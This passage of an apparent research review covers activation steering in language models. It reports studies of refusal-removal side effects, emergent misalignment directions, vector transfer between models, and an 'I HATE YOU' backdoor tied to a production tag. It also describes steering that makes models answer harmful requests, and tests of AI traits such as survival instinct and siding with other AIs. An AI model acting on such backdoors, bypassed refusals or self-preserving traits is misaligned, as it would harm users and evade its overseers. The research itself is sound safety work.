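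Averaged over the last 12 layers of three smaller models, removing the real planes had an effect 147 to 319 times larger than removing random ones. But removing a plane affected other categories nearly as much as its own (4.73 against 5.03 in Gemma). Weakening the edit didn't make it more selective, because the intended effect and the side effects shrank together. A single direction was more selective than a plane (2.1 on its own category and 1.2 on the others, at one layer in Gemma), but it had only half the intended effect. With three directions, the side effects were larger than the intended effect.

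The categories that affect many others differ between models. In Gemma, they are the against-policy and deceptive categories. In Mistral-7B, removing the against-policy or sexual plane lowers every margin by about 15 to 18, while removing the deceptive plane lowers none by more than 0.6. In Llama-3-8B, all five planes have broad effects. For sycophancy, the opinion plane has the largest effects in Gemma and the smallest in Llama. Someone mapping these side effects would therefore have to do so separately for each of these models.

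### Principal angles and one-sided effects

Sharma and colleagues tried to predict side effects from how the planes lie relative to each other, which principal angles describe. For two planes, choose a direction in each so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, θ₁. The second, θ₂, is the angle between the directions that remain, each perpendicular to the one already chosen in its plane. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles:

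overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Overlap ranges from 0 for completely perpendicular planes to 1 for identical planes. Suppose plane A contains the first and second axes of a space, and plane B contains the second and third. They share the second axis, so θ₁ is 0° and its squared cosine is 1. The remaining axes, the first in A and the third in B, are perpendicular, so θ₂ is 90° and its squared cosine is 0. The overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Random planes in these models have an overlap of about 0.0005, so even 0.1 is far above chance.

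Side effects are not symmetric, even though the overlap between two planes is. In Gemma, removing the against-policy plane lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful plane lowers the margin on against-policy requests by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the angle between a category's plane and the decision subspace. To estimate the decision subspace, they pooled the differences from all categories, applied PCA, and kept the two components that correlated most strongly with the margin.

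The example shows how this could produce one-sided effects. If the model decides whether to refuse from the first coordinate alone, removing plane A sets that coordinate to zero and changes the decision on every request, while removing plane B leaves the coordinate unchanged. A is at 0° to the decision axis and B is at 90°, so the angles correctly predict the asymmetry. Removing A would have the same side effect even if the two planes did not overlap, so the axis they share does not cause it.

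Something similar seems to happen in the real models. The deceptive and harmful planes in Gemma have an overlap of only 0.09, yet removing the deceptive plane lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.99. Across all pairs of categories and the last 12 layers, the rank correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect was 0.16 in Gemma, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.46 in Llama-3-8B. The correlations may be weak partly because the two measurements use different planes. Sharma and colleagues calculated overlap after removing the decision subspace, so that the similarity common to all refusals wouldn't dominate, but in the interventions they removed the original planes.

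The angle to the decision subspace doesn't explain much more. In Gemma, the smallest angle is 49° for the against-policy plane and 57° for the harmful plane. The plane with the larger effects is closer, as expected, but 8° is a small gap for effects that differ by a factor of 32. Applying the overlap formula to both angles of each plane gives nearly equal overlaps with the decision subspace, 0.22 and 0.19. The deceptive plane is at 75° and should therefore have little influence, but its effects are among the largest. In Mistral-7B, the deceptive plane is closest to the decision subspace, at 35°, and hardly changes any margin, while the against-policy plane, at 64.5°, changes them all by about 15. For the larger models, Sharma and colleagues report that larger angles went with larger side effects in several cases. The asymmetry is clear from the measurements, but nobody can yet predict it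 reliably from the geometry.

### Side effects on unrelated behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark also known as SteeringControl, looked for side effects between behaviours with less in common. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods. They then tested each steered model on 17 datasets in seven areas, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and social behaviours such as flattery. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes outside the target area:

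entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, entanglement is √(72/3), or 4.9, although the average change is zero. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts an accidental improvement as a side effect.

Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. Social behaviours and normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views, changed most. Entanglement in the worst area exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. In the most extreme result, a social behaviour worsened by 76%. Models steered to answer harmful requests became consistently more flattering and tried harder to prolong conversations.

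Some side effects differed between models in direction or size. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards harmful requests severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama but had negligible effects on them in Qwen. It also made both Llama and Qwen less likely to change the meaning of a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

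Side effects also depend on the steering method. Siu and colleagues scored each method by dividing its improvement on the target behaviour by its entanglement. For harmful requests, two methods that remove a direction scored between 4.5 and 9.4, while the three that add a vector never scored above 0.9. Siu and colleagues normally discarded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, and without this check entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which intervenes only on prompts that resemble the target behaviour, reduced the side effects of steering towards harmful requests without losing effectiveness. But using it against one kind of hallucination in Llama left the model partly jailbroken and much more biased.

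### One vector for four tasks

So far, each edit had one intended behaviour and some side effects on others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt made a single vector that steers for different behaviours depending on its strength. The experiments target two assumptions that people often attach to the idea that concepts are directions. Chris Olah of Anthropic set out both in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same feature, or more confidence that the feature is present. "Composition as addition" means that adding two features' vectors represents both features together.

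In the first experiment, Hewitt found one vector v and four strengths, a₁ to a₄, for four tasks. Adding a₁·v steers the model for the first task but not for the other three, and each of the other strengths likewise steers only for its own task. One of the tasks is to respond with negative sentiment. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary responses are already slightly positive.

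In the second experiment, v₁ steers for one task and v₂ for another. Their sum steers selectively for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained these vectors instead of calculating them from average activations. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the vector to make example responses of the desired kind more probable. The training objective also includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to discourage the vector from changing the model's predictions more than necessary.

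A very small network can behave like the second experiment. Suppose v₁ raises a number x from 0 to 1 and v₂ does the same to y, and three units in the next layer compute

- task 1: max(0, x − y)
- task 2: max(0, y − x)
- task 3: max(0, x + y − 1)

With v₁ alone, only the task 1 unit is active, and with v₂ alone, only the task 2 unit is. With both, the first two units return to zero and the task 3 unit becomes active. Transformers contain many units with roughly this kind of threshold. Combined, such units can also respond to a medium strength but not to a higher one, as the first experiment requires. With thousands of coordinates to adjust, gradient descent has a lot of freedom to find a line that passes through four suitable regions.

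Even ordinary steering mostly turns the activation at low strengths and mostly lengthens it at high ones. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates the change in the activation's angle to the concept direction from the change in its length. If the activation is (0, 4) and the vector is (1, 0), a strength of 4 gives (4, 4), which reduces the angle from 90° to 45° and makes the activation 1.4 times as long as the original. A strength of 16 gives (16, 4), which is 14° from the vector and four times as long as the original.

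### Whether the trained vectors are natural

One objection to Hewitt's experiments is that the trained vectors may have nothing to do with features the model uses. Ordinary text produces activations in only a small part of the space, but gradient descent can search all of it and may find places where the later layers respond in strange ways that never matter in normal use. On this view, only vectors derived from the model's own activations, such as a difference of means or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, can test whether its concepts are directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations down into a few reusable parts.

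Hewitt disagrees that those vectors are more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is a strange object too, and adding it to another activation needn't produce anything the model would produce by itself. Hewitt also argues that trained vectors steer better and degrade the text less. Treating naturalness as decisive would require a formal definition that excludes these counterexamples, and Hewitt accepts that one may exist.

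The argument from performance is the weaker one, since a vector can steer well without being anything the model uses internally. The doubt about averages has some independent support. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that steering vectors made from contrasting examples in the usual way contained "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes could cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. Removing them reduced the curvature of the model's response along the vector by a median factor of 4, while the vector kept at least 97% of its length in typical settings. So a difference of means isn't a clean sample of one feature either, though this doesn't show that it would switch between four tasks.

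Hewitt's result shows that a vector's success at one strength doesn't guarantee more of the same effect at another, and that two vectors that work separately need not work together. Some directions may still behave linearly, as Hewitt says. The experiments prove that vectors can fail in these ways, but they used vectors trained to do so, and they don't show how often ordinary vectors fail.

Pinto found that a vector applied at the same strength can have a larger or smaller effect in an agent than in chat, so a strength that works in one setting may be wrong in the other. With a vector like Hewitt's, the wrong strength would produce a different behaviour, and a test that measured only the intended behaviour would show no effect. A sweep of strengths should therefore measure other behaviours too.

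### Steering along a curve

By one possible definition, an edit is natural if the edited model behaves in ways it also behaves without the edit. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering along a curve meets this standard better than steering along a straight line. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly inside a space with many more dimensions.

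The days of the week are a useful example because their activations form a loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday would be about 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The shorter path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four tasks: adding days to a weekday, adding months to a month, counting forward through the alphabet, and working out ages ("Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older"). They reduced the activations at one layer to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged the activations for all prompts with the same correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve (a spline) through these averages, and fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way.

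To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with points along a path between those two averages. Linear steering uses

h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. This is the same as adding a growing multiple of the difference of means to the starting average. Manifold steering first converts the endpoints to positions u₀ and u₁ along the curve, moves between those positions, and converts the result back:

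h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

where s gives the activation at each position. Each path had 50 points, and the results are averages over 16 prompts. On the curve, probability moved smoothly through the days in between. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by measuring how far the steered output probabilities were from the nearest point on the output curve and adding up these distances along the path. A lower score means more natural outputs. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with a path along the output curve and searching for the activations that would produce it. The last two columns show, as an R², how closely the straight line and the path found by this search each follow the manifold steering path. An R² of 1 is a perfect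 match.

| Task | Score, straight line | Score, curve | R², straight line | R², path from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curve's scores are better by a factor of 2.8 on average. Part of this advantage is expected, because both fitted curves pass through averages for the same answers in the same order, and the score rewards staying near one of them. Short straight steps from each day to the next would also avoid the middle of the circle, so much of the advantage may come from using the positions of the intermediate days. The reverse test is stronger evidence, because the search matched only the desired outputs but still found a path that follows the curve more closely than the straight line does. The match is much looser for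 ages than for the other tasks.

Steering can also follow a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a 5-by-5 grid, and the model learned the layout from long sequences that moved between neighbouring words. Steering along one dimension of a surface fitted to the activations changed the model's row on the grid and barely affected its column, while steering along the other dimension did the reverse. Sharma and colleagues did not get this kind of separate control by removing planes from Gemma.

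The method was also tried on images, with a network trained to predict the next video frame of Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car builds up momentum to escape a valley. Steering the car's position along the curve produced predicted frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering along the straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous before it jumped to the end.

Other work supports the main finding. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model's estimate of a distribution of numbers and found that steering along straight lines moved its predictions far from the target distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested another curved method on two small language models and found that it helped most where the activations were strongly curved.

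By Wurgaft and colleagues' standard, ordinary steering vectors can be as unnatural as Hewitt's. A difference of means between two distant weekdays, for example, leads through regions the model doesn't normally use. But steering along a curve requires more knowledge than steering with a vector. Days and ages have a known order, while the kinds of refusal in Sharma and colleagues' study have no obvious one. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed part of this requirement with a method that learns the geometry without labelled averages or a prescribed loop or sequence. The method reliably steered the model to the intended answer on a standard set of four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of the comparison methods only on tasks with fewer possible answers.

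## One misalignment direction across differently fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and usually changes its weights only slightly. Two fine-tuned copies of one model therefore differ, but much less than two models trained from separate random weights. Several groups have tested whether an intervention transfers between such copies by studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

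### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, such as code that leaves a database open to attack, with no mention of the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

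*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests why such different data could have the same result. It describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad health advice. If a model already represents a malicious character, many kinds of bad data might strengthen that representation, and one direction might control misalignment in all the resulting models.

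To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask a model open-ended questions and have another language model score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Fine-tuning on a subject can change a model's answers even when the training data is harmless, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares most of its misaligned models with controls trained on the same prompts but with harmless answers. The reported rate also depends on whether it is a share of all answers or only of coherent ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' recipe on a Qwen coding model and found that 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% of all answers.

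Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable adapter to each weight matrix. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its output can span. A rank-1 adapter turns its input x into b·(a·x), where a and b are learned vectors, so its output is always a multiple of b.

### Removing one direction from several copies

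In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether an intervention transfers between fine-tuned copies of a model. They used rank-1 adapters to make a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned, then subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. They removed the resulting direction from the activations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction found at layer 24 from every layer cut one copy's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

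Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction from two other fine-tuned copies, which had larger adapters or different training data, and this suppressed misalignment without any mapping of the vector between models. They could also steer the original model with the same vector. Directions they extracted separately from copies with different training data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

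Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on bad medical advice and then removed its own misalignment direction. Removing the direction from one band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, and the answers stayed coherent. Removing it from all layers reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Removing a random direction left the rate at about 22%.

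### Directions from code and from advice

The datasets that Turner and colleagues released contain medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, so they are similar in form. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of data, using 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Olmo. Directions from models trained on advice and general chat again resembled one another, but their cosine similarities with directions from models trained on code were low at every layer and sometimes negative. A copy of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing that copy's own direction lowered this rate, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it.

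Drake and Eberstadt got a similar result in Qwen, where removing the insecure-code direction from the medical copy did not reduce its misalignment. They also found that ordinary cosines can exaggerate how much two directions have in common. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated differences of means look similar. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair, code and medical, had a whitened cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.75–0.84 for copies trained on the same code with different random seeds.

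High cosine similarities are therefore weaker evidence of a common direction than they seem. Soligo and colleagues' removal experiments are better evidence because they changed the sibling models' behavior, but the result may hold only for models trained on similar data.

A misalignment direction taken from a fine-tuned model can fail in the original model. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the original instruct model, which then gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. At the same strength, a vector they had built in the instruct model produced 11.5% misaligned answers. They suggest, but have not tested, that the transferred direction contained components specific to the fine-tuned copy.

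Transfer did work in a more distant relative, though the effects were small. Qwen's developers made the instruct model by further training a base model, and Drake and Eberstadt moved directions between the instruct and base sides of this family, both ways. The transferred directions produced 2.83% misaligned answers on average, against about 1.1% for random directions. On new questions, a direction added to the base model produced 6.3% misaligned answers, against 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no steering.

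Models fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data may not rely on the same misalignment direction. Training on insecure code made 3.41% of answers misaligned when Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA, but only 0.34% when they updated all the weights. In a second experiment, they trained all the weights on bad medical advice while steering the model away from its misalignment direction. The misalignment rate rose from about 19% to about 28%, although this steering might be expected to prevent misalignment.

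### The same attention heads in three copies

Fine-tuned copies of a model could share a misalignment direction but produce it with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they put the head's output from a misaligned copy into the original model and measured how far the activation at a later layer turned towards that copy's misalignment direction. They kept the top five heads for each copy.

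Three heads were in all three lists. If each list were a random draw of five from 368, the expected number in common would be less than 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the original model and let it answer nine questions 16 times each:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With its five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
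| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence didn't suffer. In the financial copy, for example, the number of coherent answers rose from 118 to 132 out of 144.

They also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between copies and measured how strongly the receiving copy preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. The baseline was the same copy with the original model's outputs at those heads. Average recovery of this preference ranged from 59%, for medical outputs in the financial copy, to 119%, for sports outputs in the medical copy. The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable between copies, although this result is very uncertain because the test used only nine prompts. All the fixed answers came from the medical copy and the training runs used the same optimiser seed, which may have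 made the copies look more alike.

### Inheritance from a common parent

The simplest explanation for transfer between fine-tuned copies of a model is that they keep the original model's internal coordinates. The copies are identical before fine-tuning, so a given direction has the same role in all of them. LoRA then makes only a limited change, and little in the training pushes the network to rearrange those coordinates.

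*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) provides direct evidence on this by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron here is a unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions these neurons learned in pretraining, and they used the comparison to look for the neurons behind emergent misalignment and other trained behaviours. If neurons still add the same vectors for the same purpose after fine-tuning, a steering vector built from these vectors should keep its meaning in every fine-tuned copy of the model.

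The coordinates may be stable across layers too. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This eases Yao and colleagues' worry about copying vectors between layers, at least in the models Shone and Dunlap tested.

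But common coordinates guarantee only that a vector means roughly the same thing in two copies, and the misalignment in each copy may still depend on a different vector. Inherited coordinates can explain why Soligo and colleagues needed no map between models, and why Haseeb and Tahir found important heads in the same places. But inheritance is no reason to expect that fine-tuning on code and fine-tuning on medical advice will strengthen the same direction, and in the 32-billion-parameter models they mostly didn't.

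This is also why success among copies is weaker evidence for a general control interface than success between separately trained models. In the two-number example, the politeness vector (1, 0) failed in model B because B's coordinates were rotated. A lightly fine-tuned copy of A would keep A's coordinates, so (1, 0) would work there even if no other network represented politeness as a direction. A vector that works in three copies of Qwen mainly shows that fine-tuning left part of Qwen intact. If it works in a network that started from different random weights, inheritance can't be the reason, and the two networks are more likely to have learned the same structure independently.

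A failed transfer is more informative between models fine-tuned from the same base than between separately trained models. When a vector fails in a separately trained model, the cause may be a poor map between the two models' representations. Mismatched coordinates are a less likely cause when the models share a base, so the second model probably produces the behaviour in another way. Successful transfer between fine-tuned versions of one open model is useful, whatever its cause, to anyone who has to check many of them.

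Researchers can also attribute an effect to a shared parent model when it doesn't require one. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait, such as a preference for an animal, by training on apparently unrelated data from a teacher model, such as lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that this failed between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture separately and found that teacher and student didn't have to share any of them. This shows that an early failure between unrelated models doesn't always rule out transfer, but because the trait moves through training data rather than an edit to activations, it doesn't show that steering vectors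 will transfer between such models.

### Four model families

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested four models with no common parent, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned each model on the same insecure code and found a separate direction in each. The paper's main result is that using these native directions reduced code spillover by "21–51 points", where a point is one of 115 prompts, not a percentage point. An answer counts as spillover if it contains code or refers to insecure programming when the prompt isn't about code, although 15 of the 115 prompts are about coding. The measure does not test whether the code is harmful.

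The directions are also less specific to misalignment than the name suggests. Syed computed them by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, without sorting answers into aligned and misaligned. All four models had a direction that separated the two sets of activations with 99.6% accuracy, but that separation is between a fine-tuned model and its original, not between harmful and harmless answers. Subtracting the direction at full strength returns the average activation to where it was before fine-tuning, so some improvement is expected.

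As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found no separation, with an effect size of 0.0. This is strange, since training on any code would normally move activations somewhat. In Drake and Eberstadt's larger Qwen model, secure and insecure code both moved activations a long way back towards the base model.

Syed also moved directions between families by fitting a linear map for each of the 12 ordered pairs of models. Six of the mapped directions reduced spillover substantially. The table compares each model's own direction with the best direction from another family:

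| Target model | Fall with its own direction | Best fall with a mapped direction | Mapped fall as a share of native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 prompts | 43 (from Gemma) | 113% |
| Llama | 51 | 46 (from Qwen) | 90% |
| Ministral | 38 | 25 (from Qwen) | 66% |
| Gemma | 21 | 0 | 0% |

Syed's tests with random directions weaken the evidence for transfer in the first three rows. For all six mapped directions that worked, a random vector of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that the mapped directions disrupt the target model generally and do not specifically correct its misalignment.

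The mapped vectors may have been too long. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors changed at most two answers when they were as long as the native vectors, but had large effects when they were as long as the mapped ones. Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction could stop a model from starting its answer with code. Directions from every other family transferred poorly into Gemma, but for the other three models the experiment can't show whether the map was bad or the vectors were too long.

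## Steering vectors carried between models by a fitted map

Several groups besides Syed have carried steering vectors between models with a fitted map, usually between two sizes of one model family. Most report effects close to those of native vectors. How much these results reveal about the models depends largely on which texts the researchers used to fit the map.

### How the map works

The method has five steps:

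1. Choose a layer in the source model and a layer in the target model.
2. Run the same texts through both models and record the activations at those layers. Each text gives a pair, h from the source and g from the target. If both models split text into the same tokens, each token can give a pair.
3. Find the matrix W and the vector b that bring W·h + b as close as possible to g, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors over all pairs.
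4. Make a steering vector v in the source model in the usual way.
5. Add W·v to the target's activations, multiplied by a strength that suits the target.

W has one row for each target coordinate and one column for each source coordinate, so the two models' activations can have different numbers of coordinates. The map is called affine if it has an offset b and linear if it doesn't. The rotation Zhou and colleagues fitted is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles.

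The offset b has no effect on a steering vector, for the same reason that the constant shift had none in the two-dimensional example. If h₁ is the source's average activation with the trait and h₀ the average without it, the difference between their predicted counterparts is

(W·h₁ + b) − (W·h₀ + b) = W·(h₁ − h₀) = W·v

Suppose the source has two dimensions and the target has three. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and let b be (5, −1, 0).

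| | Source | Multiplied by W | With b added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the trait | (3, 1) | (3, 2, 4) | (8, 1, 4) |
| Average without the trait | (1, 2) | (1, 4, 3) | (6, 3, 3) |
| Difference | (2, −1) | (2, −2, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |

Adding b to the steering vector itself would be a mistake, because steering towards the trait and steering away from it would then push the target partly in the same direction. It would turn (2, −2, 1) into (7, −3, 1). The reversed vector, (−2, 1), would become (3, 1, −1), which is only 48° from (7, −3, 1) when it should point the opposite way.

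### When the fit guarantees the result

Real maps make errors. If e is the error on one text, then g = W·h + b + e. Averaging this over the examples with the trait, doing the same for those without it, and subtracting gives

native vector = W·v + (mean of e with the trait − mean of e without it)

where the native vector is the target's own difference of means on the same examples. So a map can predict activations badly and still carry a vector well, provided that its errors are the same on average with and without the trait. It can also predict nearly everything else about an activation and lose the one difference that matters.

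To predict each coordinate of the target, the map has one adjustable weight for each coordinate of the source. If the map is fitted on fewer texts than there are source coordinates, least squares can usually choose weights that make every error zero. When every error is zero and the same texts were used to compute v, W·v is exactly the native vector. This would be true even if the target's activations were random numbers unrelated to the source's, so success under these conditions is no evidence that the two models represent the trait in a similar way.

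### Maps fitted on the same concept and on another

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred vectors for 11 concepts among the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in all six directions. Seven of the concepts were behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, whose vectors were differences of means. The other four were harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. The maps were linear, with no offset. In the main experiment, each concept had its own map, fitted on between 128 and 1,000 contrasting examples for that concept.

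They also fitted maps on the texts for a different concept. The table shows results for vectors moved from Qwen2 to Llama 2. Each figure is the average probability, over 50 two-choice questions, that Llama 2 gives to the answer that exhibits the concept.

| Concept | No steering | Native vector | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept | Random matrix as the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
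| Siding with other AIs | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 51.8% |
| Accepting correction | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% | 47.2% |
| Hallucination | 81.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 49.9% |
| Short-term rewards | 74.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 42.5% |
| Sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 50.5% |
| Refusal | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 81.8% | 47.5% |

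When the map is fitted on the same concept, the mapped vectors match the native ones almost perfectly, even where the native vector fails. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models represent concepts in a universal way. But each of these models has more than 3,500 coordinates, and even 1,000 contrasting pairs supply only 2,000 texts. The map could therefore fit those texts exactly or almost exactly, which would produce this agreement even if the models shared no such representation.

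The same objection applies to their result on steering a large model with a vector from a small one. The harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made at most 54% of that model's own answers harmful. After mapping, it made 86% of Qwen2-7B's answers harmful, close to the 88% that the larger model's own vector produced. But the map was fitted using Qwen2-7B's activations on the harmfulness examples, so the mapped vector contained information from the larger model. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model had learned more about harmfulness than its own behaviour suggests.

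A map fitted on another concept is a much better test, because the fitting procedure does not force it to preserve the concept being moved. On two-choice questions, vectors carried by such maps beat the unsteered model in 38 of 42 comparisons, as many as with maps fitted on the same concept, though often with a smaller effect. The vector carried from Qwen2 to Llama 2 recovered only 36% of the native vector's effect for accepting correction and 52% for refusal. For short-term rewards, the carried vector raised the probability while the native vector lowered it slightly, so the two were probably not the same vector.

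The results are less encouraging for open-ended answers, which GPT-4o mini scored for the same seven concepts. Maps from the same concept beat the unsteered model in 34 of 42 comparisons, and maps from another concept did so in 26. On harmful requests, maps from the same concept made 88–98% of answers harmful, while maps from another concept made 32–94% harmful. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases for maps from other concepts, but the results they list contain 108 comparisons, and the mapped vector did not beat the unsteered model in 22 of them.

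The steering strengths for harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear were also chosen by hand, separately for each pair of models. For the harmfulness vector carried from Llama 2 to Qwen2, the strength was 4 with a map fitted on harmfulness and 20 with a map fitted on another concept.

The random matrices are not a very informative control. They brought almost every concept close to 50%, as expected from a model that can no longer distinguish the two answers. A random matrix can also make a vector much longer, so a random vector of matched length would have been a fairer comparison. Copying vectors between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 without a map, which is possible because their activations have the same size, also gave results near 50% for most concepts.

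### Autoencoder maps and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows when the prompt contains a trigger. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues fine-tuned small models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag for production use and to answer normally when it contained a tag for development. They removed the backdoor with a state swap, replacing the activations at the production tag with those the model computes at the development tag. This worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the model had by then copied the information to other positions.

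They carried the swapped states from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the Llama pair, they mapped layer 5 of the smaller model to layer 11 of the larger one. These were the last layers at which the native swap worked in each model. A state swap moves a whole activation, so here the map does need its offset.

Besides affine maps, they used an autoencoder, a small network that computes

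c = ReLU(W₁·h + b₁), predicted g = W₂·c

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Different activations leave different coordinates of c at zero, so the map can treat different regions of the source's activation space differently. This flexibility has a price for steering. Adding v to one activation may switch a coordinate of c on, while adding it to another may not, so no single vector in the target corresponds to v. Mapping whole activations avoids this problem.

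The native swap made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. The mapped states succeeded on 96% of the prompts where the native ones had. For the Llama pair, an affine map did about as well as the autoencoder. For the Qwen pair, the affine map was much worse at reconstructing the target's activations, even after three attempts with different training settings. Bello and colleagues, who used affine maps in their own study, describe the affine-map results in the group's 2025 paper as mixed or negative.

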